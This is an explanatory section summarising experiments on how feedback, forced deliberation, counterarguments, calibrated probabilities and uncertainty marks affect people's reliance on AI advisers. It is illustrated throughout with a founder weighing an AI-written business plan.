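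## Whether feedback and other aids improve people's trust

The founder's log will help him only if it changes how he treats the next plan. In experiments, people who learned the right answers relied less on a bad AI adviser, while those who didn't kept following it. Feedback has been less effective at teaching people which pieces of advice to reject. People can also slow down or look for counterarguments before the outcome is known, but this can lead them to reject some good advice.

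### Five conversations with an adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people learn whether an adviser is reliable. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually a language model (GPT-4.5 or GPT-5) instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct.

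In the first four conversations the adviser built up a record. Depending on the group, it was right all four times, twice or never. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer. The table shows how many people ended up with the adviser's answer:

| Participants in the last conversation | Saw correct answers? | Adviser right 4 times | Right twice | Never right |
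|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, unsure of their answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Students, unsure of their answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Students, sure of their answer and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Students, sure of their answer and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| Adults, sure of their answer, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| Adults, sure of their answer, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

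The adviser's record made a large difference only when students saw the correct answers. Without them, an adviser that had always been wrong was about as persuasive as one that had always been right. The gap between 48% and 38% could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people prefer a bad adviser.

Even with feedback, students often misplaced their trust. Among the unsure students, 61% accepted the answer of an adviser they had just seen fail four times, though about 40% would have switched by chance because they had been close to guessing. The third row is more worrying. These students had been right, with an average confidence of 95%, but 67% of them switched to the adviser's wrong answer, partly because the adviser had a good record. Following a source with a good record is reasonable on average, but the founder should still check its claims when a mistake would be expensive.

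Students without feedback did notice some false claims. In the early conversations with students who had been sure of their answers, the good adviser won 81% of disagreements and the bad one 48%. Yet the students who had resisted the bad adviser were no more suspicious of it in the last conversation. People can also follow an adviser they distrust. The students who saw the bad adviser fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but most still took its final answer. A forecast log might help by turning separate doubts into a count, though Jones and colleagues didn't test one.

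People were better at resisting false claims when they were already confident. Across the four experiments, true claims had an advantage over false ones of about 17 percentage points among people who were 90% sure of their own answer, but almost none among those who were 50% sure. The owner of the bookkeeping firm might therefore reject a false claim about restaurants she knows well but accept one about software prices in another country. Confidence doesn't fully protect people from error, though, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

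In the experiment with human advisers, people finished with the AI's answer in 83% of conversations and with the human's in 65%, including conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. The AI had an advantage even before it had any record. People took its answer in 83% of first disagreements, compared with 50% for the human advisers. A good record also helped the AI far more than it helped the humans (see the last two rows of the table). But the human advisers were other participants, who had to defend an assigned answer and often knew little about the subject. A consultant who knew the restaurant trade might do much better.

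These findings come from a single session of quiz questions, in which participants saw the correct answers immediately and were not rewarded for being right. The bad adviser was also unrealistically bad. Five results are enough to identify an adviser that always fails, but too few to tell two ordinary AI systems apart.

### More trust, slightly better forecasts

Feedback can change how much people trust an AI much more than it improves their decisions. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues showed this in two online experiments with 1,511 people, reported in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (2021) and later published as *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2024). Participants read about couples who had met through speed dating and estimated the probability that each couple would want a second date. They then saw an AI's forecast for each couple and could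 revise their own.

Three of the six groups learned what the couple had done after each revised forecast. Some groups also saw a chart of the factors that mattered most to the AI, either overall or for that couple. Ahn and colleagues measured trust by how far people moved towards the AI's forecast, which researchers call the weight of advice:

$$\mathrm{WoA} = \frac{\text{first forecast} - \text{final forecast}}{\text{first forecast} - \text{AI's forecast}}$$

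Someone who starts at 40%, sees the AI's forecast of 80% and settles on 60% has moved half of the way to the AI's forecast and scores 0.5. Feedback raised this score by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The explanations raised it by 0.09 to 0.15, and only one of those four differences was statistically significant.

Accuracy improved less. In the groups without explanations, people who saw the AI's forecasts reduced their average error by 14.6%, and people who also had feedback reduced theirs by 18.5%. Feedback significantly affected accuracy in one experiment but not the other.

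The reason seems to be that people with feedback moved further towards the AI but were no better at choosing when to move. With or without feedback, about 72% of the forecasts that people changed became more accurate. Suppose the AI pulls people in the right direction 72% of the time, and they all move another ten percentage points towards it. Their average error changes by

$$0.28 \times 10 - 0.72 \times 10 = -4.4 \text{ points}.$$

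Bad moves toward the AI's answer cancel much of the benefit of good ones. A person who moved only when the AI was right would reduce her average error by 7.2 points. The founder's separate records for dates and customer numbers should help him choose when to move.

The measure of error may make the people who moved their forecasts furthest look more accurate than they were. Ahn and colleagues used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which isn't a proper score because someone who believes an event is 70% likely gets the lowest expected error by saying 100%. The researchers also checked their results with squared error, which doesn't reward exaggeration in this way.

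### After the AI makes a mistake

In the groups with feedback, people's reliance on the AI generally rose from one couple to the next, but it fell after the AI had led them away from a better forecast of their own. This result came from an exploratory analysis, but it helps reconcile two well-known findings that seem to conflict.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than the alternative. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people follow advice more readily when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person, and called this algorithm appreciation. Both findings can be true if people expect a lot from an algorithm at first and lose faith when they see it fail. The experiments by Jones and colleagues fit this explanation, since people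 relied heavily on the AI from the first conversation and mostly changed their behaviour when they learned of its errors.

Losing trust in an adviser is a mistake only if the alternative is worse. The speed-dating AI was more accurate than its users on average, and those who relied on it less after a bad result tended to make larger errors on the next couple. People who relied less on an adviser that had failed four times out of four were right to do so. The founder's first app fell 38% short of its subscriber target, but if his own sales forecasts usually miss by half, that one result is no reason to prefer them.

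### What training did for human forecasters

People can also learn to make better forecasts of their own. In the Good Judgment Project, researchers entered volunteers in a two-year forecasting tournament on world politics. Mellers and colleagues (2014) reported that training in probability, which covered reference classes and common biases, improved calibration and discrimination. Working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together also improved both.

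Someone with that training would probably compare the meal-planning app with similar ones before accepting the plan's 80% figure. But the volunteers practised forecasting events, whereas the founder has to judge how often the AI system's forecasts are right and recognise when they draw on information he lacks. Someone who forecasts well may still overrule a more accurate AI system too often, so the tournament is only indirect evidence that training would help people rely on AI appropriately.

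### Thinking before accepting the advice

Making people think before they accept an answer is one aid that doesn't depend on outcomes. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) analysed the answers of 199 people who were shown photographs of meals and asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in three quarters of the questions.

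Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. Buçinca and colleagues combined the results of these three designs:

| | Suggestion at once | Made to think first | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
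| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |

Thinking first reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points but did not make people more accurate overall. Judging by the averages, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. This loss cancelled the gain from lower overreliance because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. When the answer also had to include the best replacement, the effect on overreliance was smaller and not statistically significant (26% compared with 30%).

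The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. But deciding first also gives the founder a forecast of his own to score later. At 30 seconds each, ten important forecasts would take him five minutes. That is worthwhile if a wrong forecast could lead him to hire two people too early, but not for small claims that the AI system nearly always gets right.

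### Counterarguments when trust is high

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried to help people only when their trust was likely to mislead them, rather than slowing them down every time. Graduates answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI, saw the correct answer after every one, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

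These ratings predicted the doctors' mistakes. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The researchers therefore added reasons to doubt the AI's answer when trust was above 8, and reasons to believe it when trust was below 5.

On problems where the person and the AI initially disagreed, showing counterarguments when trust was high reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%, depending on the task. On the same problems, showing supporting arguments when trust was low reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%. Showing the same arguments every time, regardless of trust, helped less. When the AI was overconfident, people who always saw counterarguments did worse at high trust than people who never saw any.

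A smaller test used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 30 people in each group. When trust was low or high, the arguments raised accuracy from 58.4% to 67.8%. The model is old and small, but the simulated AI had produced a similar pattern.

People who saw a supporting argument had to wait only 15 seconds before they could answer. When people's trust was high, a ten-second pause with no new information also reduced overreliance, so some of the benefit of counterarguments may come from taking longer. Telling people with low trust that the AI was "thinking" for ten seconds didn't help them.

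This approach needs care outside the experiment. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a trust rating of 9 is reasonable, and counterarguments could persuade someone to reject good advice. The participants had also seen the AI's results, whereas someone reading a new plan may base their trust entirely on its style. It is also hard to determine when an AI system should intervene, because the best of several methods for estimating trust from people's earlier answers had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the trust they reported.

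The founder can rate his own trust in each important forecast before acting on it. If his rating is high, he can ask the AI system for the strongest reasons the forecast might fail and check any he hadn't considered. If it is low, he can ask for the evidence in the forecast's favour before he rejects it.

### Better probabilities and finer warnings

Showing people accurate probabilities would be a more direct aid. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested whether people respond to better calibration. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers and could revise their decisions after seeing the probability that a borrower would repay. In both experiments, people judged 20 cases and saw the outcome after each one.

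Calibration reduced the rain model's expected calibration error from about 9 percentage points to less than 1, and the loan model's from about 6 to less than 1. People did not report more trust in the calibrated models or follow their forecasts more closely when making decisions. The models had been only slightly miscalibrated, so participants may have had little chance to notice the improvement in 20 cases. A plan whose 80% forecasts come true half the time would need a much bigger correction.

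Nizri and colleagues got a response only when they also adjusted the probabilities for the way people seem to read them. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, people treat a probability $p$ roughly as if it were

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

The study used $\gamma = 0.71$, at which people treat an 80% chance as about 68%. To compensate, its method displays a calibrated 80% as about 94%. People's decisions then followed the displayed forecasts more closely than with calibration alone.

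The researchers reported only trust and the correlation between forecasts and actions, so their results don't show that people made better decisions. The adjusted figures could also do harm in a business plan. A founder who entered 94% in his budget or forecast log would be using a number he knew was wrong, and would do better to keep the 80%.

A plan could also mark its doubtful statements. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people eight hard medical questions and gave them answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty score. The other groups saw a score for the whole answer, for each step of its reasoning, or for individual words. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding.

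| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Searched the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 66% | 34% |
| The whole answer | 66% | 62% | No significant change |
| Each reasoning step | 67% | 65% | 25% |
| Individual words | 73% | 65% | No significant change |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or the time people took. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each reasoning step reduced web searches and the use of links, perhaps because readers felt the AI had already done the checking. A founder who sees a confidence score beside each assumption might likewise feel less need to open the source.

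The experiment can't isolate the effect of detail because each display used a different layout and the word scores came from a different method of estimating uncertainty. The scores were also often overconfident. More accurate scores might work better, as might wording that matches a model's internal confidence, which looked promising in the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues. For now, a mark beside a doubtful claim is most useful to someone who takes it as a reason to check the claim.

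### From a quiz to a twelve-month plan

These experiments on AI advice tested people in short sessions and didn't ask them to judge a long plan. Jones and colleagues warn that feedback in ordinary life often comes late, and that a business decision can fail for reasons unrelated to the advice. The founder found out after six months that his subscriber forecast was too high, but there were a dozen possible explanations for the shortfall. The trial of an AI business adviser in Kenya followed owners for months, but its main results concern revenue and profit, so it doesn't show how their trust changed as results came in.

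A more direct test would give AI-written plans to several hundred business owners and ask a randomly chosen half to record and score the forecasts every month. Researchers would need to count how often owners followed good and bad advice, because stated trust can change while decisions stay the same. They would also need to include forecasts for both the next month and the end of the year, because owners might learn to judge monthly sign-up forecasts well and still trust the revenue forecast for month 12 far too much.
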